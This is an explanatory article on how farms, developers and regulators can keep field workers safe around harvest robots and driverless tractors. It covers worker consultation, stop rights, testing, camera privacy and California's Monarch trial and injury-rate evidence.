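Workers had experienced discrimination and harassment, and in their answers on inclusion they imagined robots that could train people, support solidarity in the crew and help ensure fairer treatment from managers. They also feared losing the camaraderie that matters so much in this work. A harvest-aid robot could unintentionally cause that loss, because pickers who no longer carry their own trays may no longer meet each other on the way.

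*Harvesting Perspectives* turns these accounts into requirements and recommendations for designers and policymakers. Malik sums up their aim as design that puts safety, dignity and fairness first. Interviews like these are a good way to find problems that an engineer hasn't thought of, but not to measure how many pickers share them. No one has shown that the robots workers imagined would help, though Malik plans to test some of the ideas in simulation.

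The same researchers also interviewed twelve warehouse workers, who made more specific requests. According to Civic and Responsible AI's *AI and workers*, the resulting proposals included privacy controls that vary by zone, notices when surveillance is on, and manual overrides. All three could also work on a farm.

*Investigating robot acceptance in UK agriculture* surveyed agricultural workers and found that their acceptance of robots varied considerably by farming sector and job. A farm that asks only its tractor drivers therefore learns little about what its pickers would accept. Respondents preferred robots that assist people and particularly disliked robots that make operational decisions.

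Glastuinbouw Nederland, the Dutch greenhouse growers' association, hosts an interview guide that other farms could borrow from. The interviewer first asks about the worker's problems, such as heat, not knowing what to harvest next, trouble communicating with management, or being valued only for efficiency. The interviewer then asks which tasks technology could take over, and in a second round shows the worker a concept. Starting with problems lets the worker say, for example, that better ventilation would help more than a robot in a hot greenhouse.

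### Whom the developers ask

Most robots reach the farm with their main features already fixed, so it matters whom the developer consulted. *Exploring inclusion in UK agricultural robotics development* (Ayris, Jackman and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 11 people developing robots for field and polytunnel crops in the UK, out of 24 who were identified; the other 13 did not agree to an interview. All 11 had involved farmers or growers, three had involved insurers, and only one had involved pickers.

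When the researchers asked the developers whom they would like to involve in future, two developers named agricultural workers and three named nobody. Developers often used "end user" to mean the farmer or manager who would buy the robot. That definition makes some sense for a robot meant to replace pickers, but not for one that has to drive up to them forty times a day.

Language was the most common barrier, mentioned by four of the 11 developers, and one was using a translator for interviews. But Ayris and colleagues argue that translation would not be enough, because developers would still have to build relationships with workers and give them time to take part. Seven developers found people through formal industry networks, which are unlikely to include seasonal pickers.

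The developers consulted people mostly for technical reasons. They wanted to understand the problem, settle the requirements and give users confidence in the machine, and none gave an ethical reason. Leaving out pickers is a mistake even for these technical purposes. A grower can describe the bed spacing but may not know that a picker lies half on her side to reach the last fruit, and the developers need to train the detector to recognize that posture.

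The researchers did only eleven interviews, though these covered nearly half of the developers they could find. They didn't prompt interviewees with a list of groups, so a developer may have consulted workers and forgotten to mention it. Practice may also have changed since then.

Ayris and colleagues recommend that developers identify everyone a robot will affect before they plan whom to consult, and that they work with social scientists. They also want funders to make wider inclusion easier and more attractive. They cite *Automating Agroecology* (Ditzler and Driessen, 2022) as an example. It describes discussion groups, workshops and design challenges in the Netherlands about a robot for fields that mix many crops in small patches. The ideas ranged from full automation to tools with no automation. People consulted in an open process can therefore conclude that a job doesn't need a robot,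 which a company selling one is less likely to do. The participants were mainly specialists, however, so the project is a better model for running workshops than for reaching pickers.

A buyer can put some pressure on developers by asking which pickers tried the robot, in what language they gave their opinions, and what the developer changed as a result.

### What a farm should put in place

The first measure is a written right to stop the machine. The wording can be short: "Anyone may stop any machine if they think someone could get hurt. Nobody loses pay, hours or future work for it, even if they were wrong." The words "even if they were wrong" matter because a picker has only a second or two to decide, and she will hesitate if she has to be sure.

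To keep that promise, the farm has to pay all waiting workers their average earnings. In the platform example, that costs €9 a stop, or €27 for three stops in a day. Some growers will worry that workers will press the button to rest. A separate paid pause removes most of the reason to do that, and counting stops per crew would reveal an odd pattern without naming anyone.

A farm that hires through a contractor can't make the promise alone, so their contract should repeat it and let the contractor bill the farm for stopped time. Retaliation would still be hard to prove, because a worker who isn't called back next season gets no dismissal letter. Someone would have to compare the names of workers who stopped machines with the next season's crew list. A union or local workers' organisation could hold those names instead of the farm or the contractor.

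The second measure is to name a person responsible for the machine on each shift. That person needs the authority to keep it switched off for the rest of the day, and needs to share a language with the crew or have an interpreter on the phone. The crew foreman may be a poor choice, though often the obvious one. Workers in Ontario said that their supervisors' pay depended on output and labour costs, and a foreman paid this way loses money whenever he agrees that a robot should stay stopped.

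Training comes third, and it should be in the languages the crew speaks. Written translations won't reach everyone. The Ontario researchers sometimes had to read their survey aloud to workers who struggled with reading, and a Spanish leaflet may be no use to a picker in California whose first language is Mixteco, an Indigenous language of Mexico.

A useful session takes place beside the real machine, before anyone works near it:

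- Everyone presses a stop button while wearing work gloves, and sees how far the machine travels afterwards.
- The trainer puts a dummy in the row, standing and then kneeling under leaves, so that people learn when the machine fails to detect it.
- Each person practises telling the named person that the machine must stay stopped.
- The crew repeats the stop under ordinary working conditions.

The last step matters because a shouted warning or a horn that everyone hears in a quiet yard may not carry over music in the field. Lookout, a Californian news outlet, describes a strawberry crew near Salinas picking to loud music from a parked vehicle. A twenty-minute session for 25 pickers costs €150 in wages at the rate used earlier, plus the cost of the trainer. Workers who join mid-season need the session too.

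Training also has limits. It can teach a picker that the robot doesn't detect her when she kneels, but a farm that does nothing else about this defect makes her responsible for it.

Workers should be able to get a machine's settings changed by complaining. If a picker says the robot waits too close behind her, for example, the named person could lengthen the following distance that day and tell the crew about the change. If the maker has locked the setting, the farm should send the maker the complaint and, if the problem is dangerous, keep the robot out of that crew's rows. A complaint from any worker should be enough to have a machine temporarily slowed or made more cautious. Making it faster or less cautious should take longer and require a new check of its stopping distance.

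Most of the evidence for these four measures is about the problem each is meant to solve, so whether they work is largely a matter of judgement.

| Measure | What the evidence supports | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Written right to stop without losing pay | Workers in Ontario lost pay for slowness and faced questions for standing still | That a written promise would make people press the button |
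| Named person who answers | Workers there linked pressure from supervisors to how supervisors were paid | That someone without an output bonus would respond better |
| Training in the crew's languages on the real machine | UK developers named language as a barrier; some workers in Ontario needed a survey read aloud | That practice prevents injuries, and that 20 minutes is enough |
| Complaints that change settings | One UK developer said growers trusted the process more once they saw their feedback in it | That pickers would react as growers did |

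Better evidence may take time to emerge. Nettle and Ingram (2025), in *Smart farming technologies and changes to farm work*, note that research on responsible innovation in farming has not covered how new technology changes the work, though understanding these changes could guide training.

### Cameras that protect the picker and measure her

A robot has to detect where people are to avoid hitting them. The strawberry robot from UC Davis also uses each picker's location and picking speed to reach her on time. A manager could use the same data to rank the crew or to question a picker about why she stood still at a particular time. In the EU, software used that way would fall under the AI Act's employment category.

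A machine can detect a worker without recording her. A protective stop needs an image of the picker for a fraction of a second, and nobody has to keep it. A remote supervisor can also watch live video without storing it. Agri-Pulse reports that when one of Monarch's tractors stops for safety, the operator gets a 360-degree live view. That view could show everyone nearby, not just the person who set off the stop.

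Farms want recordings mostly to find out why a machine did or didn't stop. Each way of protecting workers' privacy makes that somewhat harder.

Blurring faces in footage of a near miss keeps the distance and posture visible, which are the most important facts, but the farm can no longer see whether the picker was looking at the robot and may not know whom to ask. Blurring also protects the picker less than it seems to, because anyone with the crew list can work out who was in row 14 at that time. If the blurring software relies on the robot's own detector, it will also miss the face of anyone the robot failed to detect.

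To avoid keeping video of the whole day, the robot could continuously record over its footage and save only the 30 seconds before and after each stop. With 30 stops in a ten-hour shift, that leaves half an hour of video, or 5% of the day. But if the robot fails to detect a picker, it doesn't stop, and the footage of its worst failure is erased. A button that lets workers save the last few minutes would preserve some of this footage, and so would saving a small random sample of ordinary footage. If a picker reports a sore back three weeks later, the footage showing how the robot hurried her will still be gone.

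A third choice is to keep the recordings but bar their use for pay or discipline. This keeps the most evidence for investigating accidents, but it also requires the most trust from workers. Some of the Ontario workers didn't know where their data went, so a promise they couldn't check would have been worth little to them. The farm could store safety footage apart from the payroll system, log everyone who opens it, and let a representative of the crew read the log. The farm would have to keep tray counts for piece-rate pay, but it could delete locations and idle times at the end of the shift. It then couldn't check later whether the robot kept slower pickers waiting longer.

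The bar on using video to punish workers also makes discipline harder. If someone tapes over a sensor, the farm can't use the video against them, but it can still repair the sensor and ask why the crew wanted it covered. A farm that wants an exception for deliberate acts that endanger others should write it down before an incident, because an exception invented afterwards will look like a broken promise. The farm should also require the crew's representative to be present when anyone uses the exception.

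The easiest protection is to set zones, such as those around the toilets and the lunch area, where the robot still detects people but doesn't record them. There would then be no footage if something went wrong there. A light that shows when the machine is recording would meet the warehouse workers' request for notices.

Workers don't always want less recording, however. Workers in the King's College London study feared surveillance but also hoped that robots could make the workplace more accountable. A picker who reports harassment a week after it happened may wish the farm had kept more footage. The farm could let workers ask for footage of themselves and have it kept past the deletion date. That would give them some of the control that recordings normally give only to managers.

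### Who should have a say

Both sides in California say they are protecting farm workers. Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers told the standards board's hearing that without a human safety operator on the tractor, the risk to workers in front of it or behind it was very significant. Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, said the company had invited unions to collaborate on its trial, but they replied that they could never see a world without a driver on board. If his account is accurate, Monarch offered the unions a say only in how to run driverless tractors, while the unions objected to having them at all.

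Manufacturers wanted the discussion to stay on safety and engineering. Igino Cafiero, who then ran Bear Flag Robotics, objected when board members turned to job losses, and asked for an advisory committee to review the technical details. His objection was reasonable, since the board writes safety rules, not employment policy. But jobs and safety are hard to separate on a farm, because a grower who uses robots to run a smaller crew may put more strain on each remaining picker.

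Growers have good reasons to want a large say, because they pay for the machine, know the ground and lose money if the fruit rots. UK growers surveyed in *Adoption of autonomous robots in the soft fruit sector* were generally optimistic about the robots. Peter O'Driscoll heads the Equitable Food Initiative, which certifies produce farms. In The Packer's *What Does the Future Hold for Labor in an Ag Tech World?*, he says workers used to see mechanisation as a direct threat when they tried to improve their wages, but with too few people to do the work, he expects technology to support labour more than replace it.

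California's committee eventually invited similar numbers of worker and industry organisations. The roster in the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists eight unions and other organisations that represent or advise farm workers, and eight growers' bodies, farms and manufacturers. One invited member is the president of a ranch, but the roster doesn't identify anyone as a picker.

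Farm workers also had little say in the earlier hearing. According to Agri-Pulse, the only farm worker to speak was Hernan Hernandez, a former farm worker who now directs the California Farmworker Foundation, and he phoned in after hours of discussion. "The missing link within the discussion is a farmworker," he said. In his experience, workers put safety first, but many also want the chance to earn higher wages. Requiring a driver on every tractor would do little to help a picker who hopes to become a robot supervisor.

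Workers still need organisations to represent them, because those who can't safely complain to an employer can't safely negotiate with one either. The workers interviewed in Ontario thought employers and the government were unlikely to improve conditions without outside pressure. But their views on technology and collective action seemed to vary, including by nationality, so one representative may not speak for a whole crew.

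On a single farm, it seems reasonable to have the crew choose a representative from each main language group and to pay the representatives for time spent in meetings. They should see the robot before the farm orders it, while the farm can still choose a different machine or none. After that, the grower could still decide where and when the robot works, but would need the representatives' agreement to make any setting less cautious.

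## Checking that the oversight works

A farm can only find out whether these arrangements work by trying them with its own machine, crew and field. Workers who can easily reach a stop button in a dry yard may not be able to reach it from between two raised beds. A supervisor who did well in training may still miss an alert while on the phone to the foreman.

### A test sequence

The tests start with paperwork and end with a normal shift, so the crew works around the machine only after it has passed the tests that don't involve them. If the machine or a person fails a test, the farm fixes the problem or changes where people work, then repeats that test before going on.

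1. Check the documents.
2. Drive the machine towards a dummy.
3. Have field workers stop it.
4. Have the supervisor stop it.
5. Cut the radio link.
6. Watch a normal shift.

The documents should let the tester predict what will happen in the field. They need to give the machine's stopping distance at working speed, how long it keeps running after losing its link, the conditions in which it detects people poorly, and the name of the person responsible on each shift. A missing or wrong figure is a failure. If the maker gives a stopping distance of two metres and the machine takes three, the farm has based its zones on a wrong figure, even if stopping in three metres would have been safe that day.

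The dummy trials start on open ground, with an adult-sized dummy standing and the machine at its lowest speed. The tester then sets the dummy kneeling, first in the open and then under leaves, and repeats each posture at working speed, in dust and with the sun low behind the dummy. If the machine has a thermal camera, the dummy needs to be warm.

A farm can test against the distances in the conditions that Cal/OSHA set for Monarch's driverless tractor. *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022) includes the full conditions as an attachment. The tractor could go no faster than 5 km/h. It had to give a visible and audible warning when it detected someone 5 to 10 metres ahead, brake for anyone 2 to 5 metres away, and stop completely before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres). With the half-second delay and the braking assumed earlier, a tractor at 5 km/h needs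 1.2 metres to stop, and a person walking towards it covers about 1.6 metres in that time. Adding the 2.1 metres of clearance gives 4.9 metres, so braking for a person 5 metres away is just early enough at this speed, and a faster machine needs longer distances.

A machine that misses one person in ten would still get through thirty test runs without a miss about 4% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 runs. A farm can therefore use a dummy to find gross faults, but it has to get evidence of reliability from the maker. If the machine misses the dummy even once in a given posture, it fails the test for that posture, and the farm should keep people who are working in that posture out of the machine's way until the maker has fixed the fault.

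In the third test, everyone who will work near the machine tries to stop it without help, wearing gloves and starting from their usual working position. A raised flag signals the danger, because a dummy would trigger the protective stop before the worker could press the button. If a worker takes three seconds to press it, a robot moving at 2 mph travels nearly three metres, so the test also shows how close the robot can come before the button is too slow to help. A 92% pass rate isn't good enough. If 23 of 25 workers can stop the machine, the other two need a wearable stop or work somewhere else.

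The supervisor's test should be unannounced and start while another machine already needs help. The tester triggers a "possible person" alert and times the response. Then, with the drive locked, the supervisor answers 20 restart prompts, 10 of them with a dummy beside or under the machine. The supervisor should refuse those 10, an override rate of 50%, and fails the test by approving any of them.

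To test the radio link, the tester disconnects the control station while the machine is moving. The machine should stop within the documented time, and the screen should show that the link is down instead of freezing on the last picture. When the tester reconnects the station, the machine must stay where it is. The tester then removes the battery from a wearable stop and checks that the machine stops again.

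Finally, an observer watches an ordinary shift, preferably at the peak of the harvest. The observer counts how often the machine stops with nobody in the way, looks for taped levers and covered sensors, and records every close call. Under Cal/OSHA's definition for the Monarch trial, which works well here, a close call happens when a person has to move quickly because the tractor looks as if it may hit them. If the observer counts four in a day and the farm's own log has one, months without an entry in that log are little evidence that no close calls happened. An inspector should also interview workers privately, as Cal/OSHA reserved the right to do, since few pickers will criticise a robot in front of the foreman.

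| Measure | How to get it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the flag or alert to the person's first action | Leaves too little time to stop the machine |
| Time to stop | From the flag or alert until the wheels and the tool are still | Longer than the machine would take to reach someone, or than the farm's limit for urgent alerts |
| Share of workers who can stop the machine unaided | Every worker tries | Anyone who works near it can't |
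| Override rate | Restart prompts with known answers | Any restart approved with the dummy in danger |
| False stops per hour | Observed shift | More than the farm assumed when it set the number of machines per supervisor |
| Close calls | Observed shift and private interviews | Any that the farm doesn't log and investigate |

The limits on stopping time follow from the machine's speed, but the others are judgements that a farm may want to adjust.

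Monarch had to test its tractors' detection and braking every day before work, and again whenever they moved to a new address. A farm could do the same with one dummy run and one press of the button, and repeat the whole sequence when the crew, the crop height or the software changes. A software change is the easiest to overlook. Cal/OSHA wanted a record of every upgrade to the tractor's image-recognition computer, because a new version may miss people the old one detected.

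### What the maker should already have tested

Part 4 of ISO 18497 covers the maker's own checks. In it, ISO separates verification, which is collecting evidence that each protective measure works, from validation, which includes reviewing whether the tests were the right ones. Makers can verify a measure in five ways:

- **inspection or observation**, by eye and ear
- **measurement** against a specified limit
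- **tests**, such as injecting a fault on purpose, running a part until it wears, or checking whether the machine detects a person
- **simulation** of the machine under the expected conditions
- **analysis**, such as listing every way a part could fail and tracing the effects

A table in part 4 requires at least two methods of checking for most design clauses in the rest of the series and at least one for the others. The maker then validates the result by reviewing the setup and conditions of the tests, how far the risk has fallen, how dependable the control system is, and the information for users in the manual.

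The binding text sets no maximum miss rate and no minimum number of test runs. The four annexes cover the physical properties of people, environmental influences and test objects in more detail, and include about 25 pages of example procedures, but they are only guidance. Two makers could therefore both comply after testing with quite different dummies and weather.

Leaving this open makes sense because a milking robot and a 12-tonne tractor need different tests. Until standards for particular kinds of machine exist, a buyer should ask the maker how it tested the detection of people, what the dummy looked like, and how many runs it did with the dummy in each posture. Part 4 doesn't apply to machines built before its publication in July 2024, so the maker of an older robot may have no such file. Inspectors can buy Part 4 from ISO for 181 Swiss francs.

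Shared test methods still seem to be missing. The organisers of SAFER AG, a workshop series on farm robot safety, list consistent testing methods and realistic farm conditions among the things needed to decide when a machine is "safe enough", according to the University of Illinois' *2026 safer ag workshop* (2026).

### A safety case for strawberry robots

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The MeSAPro project worked on one for strawberry farms from 2020 to 2022. Its partners were the University of Lincoln and Saga Robotics, which makes the Thorvald robot. The University of York's *robots to support farming* describes the aim as setting requirements for robots that work safely around fruit pickers. The reason it gives is that agricultural workers are 1% of Britain's workforce but suffer 20% of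 its workplace deaths.

The project studied two scenarios. In the first, the robot treats plants with ultraviolet light (UV-C) to control disease, and the researchers assessed the probability that it would injure someone. In the second, which they call "logistics" mode, the robot carries fruit for pickers. For this scenario they developed human-aware navigation, which takes nearby people into account when planning the robot's movements.

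Each scenario needs its own safety case, because the robot can injure people in different ways. UV-C can harm eyes and skin without any contact. If the robot makes a protective stop next to a person but leaves its lamps on, it may do more harm than if it had driven past. When it carries crates, the main danger is hitting or pinning someone, and it can't simply keep away, because it has to come to the picker. A farm could set out the two arguments like this:

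| Scenario | How someone gets hurt | Safe state | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UV-C treatment | Someone enters the row and the light reaches them | Stopped, with the lamps off | Time from detection to lamps off, and how far harmful light travels |
| Carrying crates | The robot hits or pins a kneeling picker | Stopped, clear of her body | Detection distance for each posture, and contact force if it touches her |

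A simple way to estimate the probability of injury is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Suppose someone enters a row under treatment on one night in 50, the robot fails to detect one such person in 100, and half of those it misses don't get away in time. The chance of an injury is then 1 in 10,000 per night. Locking a gate so that people get in only one night in 500 would reduce the risk as much as a detector that misses a tenth as many people, probably at much lower cost. The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs, and the robot's maker can't supply the figure for how often people enter, because that depends on the farm.

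The University of Lincoln says the project was integrating its protective measures into the software that commercial Thorvald robots run. This suggests that Saga Robotics, which makes the robots, found the measures practical, but it isn't evidence that they reduce injuries. Because Saga Robotics took part in the project, an independent check would still be useful.

### The Monarch trial

California hoped to get evidence about real workers from Monarch's trial. Cal/OSHA started working out the terms with the company in January 2020 and approved the trial in August 2021. The approval allowed three tractors to work at two vineyards for up to five years, doing only grape work such as mowing and spraying. The first two stages, much like those in Monarch's later petition, called for at least 500 hours with an operator on the tractor and then another 500 with nobody on board. In a third stage, driverless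 work would continue with live video and reports every six months.

A single close call would keep the tractor from moving to the next stage. In stage two, an operator on site had to check the live video at every alert and at least twice an hour. If a field worker or the tractor triggered an emergency stop, the operator had to speak to someone standing at the tractor before moving it again. This is a good rule for any farm that restarts machines remotely, because the person there can see under the machine.

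Signs at each corner and entrance of the field gave the contact details of someone who could quickly stop the tractor. They were in English, Spanish and any other languages the crew spoke. Operators learned how to free a person pinned under the tractor.

Other conditions made the tractor's task easier. Everyone in the field had to wear a high-visibility vest, and nobody could lie down or wear headphones except for work. The steep parts of one vineyard were off limits. An experiment on workers would be hard to justify without such precautions, but even if this one had found no problems, the result would have applied only to alert people in high-visibility vests on gentle slopes.

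Cal/OSHA let Monarch count 500 hours it had already run as stage one, and stage two began in January 2022. Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. The detection count, which averages more than one a minute, excludes anyone the tractor failed to detect and may include the same person many times. An operator was probably on board for most of the 590 hours.

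On 17 February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff visited the test and found that someone had moved the workers out of the field. Berg wrote that this defeated the test's purpose, which was to see whether the tractor could avoid hitting them, and that the terms needed revising. He doesn't say why the workers were moved. It may have been caution, but the terms also gave the company a reason to keep people away, since any close call would have blocked its progress. A better design would have required a minimum number of encounters, starting with dummies, and treated close calls as results to learn from.

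When the board refused Monarch's petition in 2022, it told its staff to follow this trial. Much of the state's plan for gathering evidence therefore depended on one start-up. The Mendocino Voice reports that Monarch has laid off its workforce, citing state notices that list 97 layoffs at two Livermore addresses on 19 November 2025. The trial's five-year term ended in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

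### What a record without injuries can show

Cal/OSHA considered Monarch's 590 hours too few to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator at the controls. A short calculation shows how far short they fell. If injuries happen independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the one for which e^(−rn) = 0.05. That makes rn about 3, so:

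**95% upper bound on the injury rate ≈ 3 / n per hour**

For 590 hours, the upper bound is about one injury every 200 hours, or one every five weeks for a tractor that works 40 hours a week. The record alone can't rule out a rate that high, though nobody thinks the tractor was that dangerous.

Robots that work 10,000 hours without injuring anyone could still have an injury rate as high as one per 3,300 hours. Ten robots that each work 1,000 hours would reach 10,000 hours in a season, so a farm could have no injuries in its first year with machines that injure as many as three people a year on average. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours, the farm would need 300,000 hours without an injury.

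The calculation counts only hours of shared work, so half a million hours in orchards closed to workers add nothing to n. It also assumes that every injury is recorded, but the Rural Health Information Hub's *Rural Agricultural Health and Safety* notes that farm injuries and deaths often aren't. If workers report only half of their injuries, the bound doubles, and 10,000 hours with no reported injuries are consistent with a rate as high as one injury per 1,700 hours.

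California's committee found almost no injury data. Calculating an injury rate also requires data on hours worked, which is missing too. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner's office doesn't register, inspect or keep an inventory of these machines. It learns about new ones from growers, field days and public announcements, The Mendocino Voice reports.

The committee had little other evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Documents, Comment Letters and Emails Shared with Committee Members* (2025) lists six documents besides the letters and emails. One analyses past farm deaths to inform the design of autonomous machines, and another is an opinion poll, but none of the titles mentions an injury caused by a driverless machine.

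A single accident wouldn't settle the rate either. One injury in 10,000 hours moves the upper bound only from one in 3,300 hours to one in 2,100. Its cause is far more useful, provided somebody investigates it properly. Monarch had to investigate every injury, every known close call and every unintended contact, however slight, and record which of these had contributed:

- crops, dust, fog, snow or rain hid the person
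- something blocked the sensors
- the light was too poor or too strong
- a sensor was out of line
- the terrain caused the failure
- the computer was overloaded and responded late

A farm can use the same list of causes in its own incident form. The form should also record the software version and whether the supervisor had received an alert, because none of the listed causes covers a late human response.

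### Ways out of the impasse

Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that Monarch's collapse changed nothing, because California's rule had never allowed the work that would produce the evidence. The only exception is an experimental variance, which another maker, Agtonomy, applied for in January 2025. But Monarch took 19 months to agree the terms of its variance, and if others take as long, a start-up that raises money every 18 months may not survive until testing begins.

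One possible solution is Cal/OSHA's proposal to begin with small, slow machines, but it may be too narrow even for light robots. The Thorvald units at Bonterra's vineyard weigh about 900 pounds, so the proposal's 500-pound limit would exclude the robots that MeSAPro studied.

The state could also use data from elsewhere. According to Agri-Pulse, when Miiller asked whether out-of-state trials would do, the safety specialist John Shutske replied that the question was mainly whether people would trust the data. Some of the data should transfer well, such as a tractor's stopping distance on dry soil or how dust on the lens affects a camera. But how often people step into the tractor's path depends on the crop and the crew, so a trial in Midwestern grain would be little help in estimating the risk to a lettuce crew that walks beside the machine all day.

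Tim Bucher, who runs Agtonomy, suggested demonstrating to Cal/OSHA how machines with human operators work in the field. The board does need to know how safe tractors with drivers are before it can tell whether driverless ones are as safe. But people drive more carefully in front of a regulator, so recording close calls around ordinary tractors during normal work would give a fairer comparison.

Mandatory records of near misses would produce evidence fastest, because near misses are more common than injuries. One of the options California's staff drafted would require prompt reports of them. Emily Bryson of the state's pesticide department doubted that agencies could sift so much data, and warned that it might be out of date by the time they had it. Automatic records can also be incomplete, because a machine can log the people it detects and the stops it makes, but not a picker it fails to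 detect. Workers therefore need to report near misses too, and they will do so only if they lose nothing by it.

Miiller proposed an interim period in which autonomous machines could work in Californian fields while the state collected its own data. This would be the fastest way to fill the gap in the data, but crews would bear the risk while the state collected it. If the board ever agrees, it could reasonably require a tested way for every worker to stop the machines and public counts of close calls.

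The most developed proposals come from SAFER AG, which held workshops in 2022 and 2024 with support from the US Department of Agriculture. In 2025 Shutske and ten colleagues published the resulting recommendations on risk assessment, data, design standards and regulation. In his slides for California's committee, Shutske asked what a machine had encountered, what the conditions were at each close call and success, and whether a test's difficult conditions resembled those on real farms.

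The paper proposes pooling the data without names, grouped by type of work and sensor, such as all tractors that use lidar for tillage. Thirty farms that each shared 10,000 hours would together have the 300,000 hours that no single farm could collect in a reasonable time. Workshop participants also suggested that federal agencies support the research, which could spare California some of the work that worried Bryson.

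Makers may still hesitate to share data on close calls. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025), a companion paper from the 2022 workshop, lists intellectual property concerns and logistical barriers among the obstacles to safety research. Removing names from the pooled data should make sharing easier, but it would also keep a grower from learning that one lidar tractor caused most of the close calls. A regulator could keep the names private and publish only the totals, identifying a model only if it did much worse than the rest.
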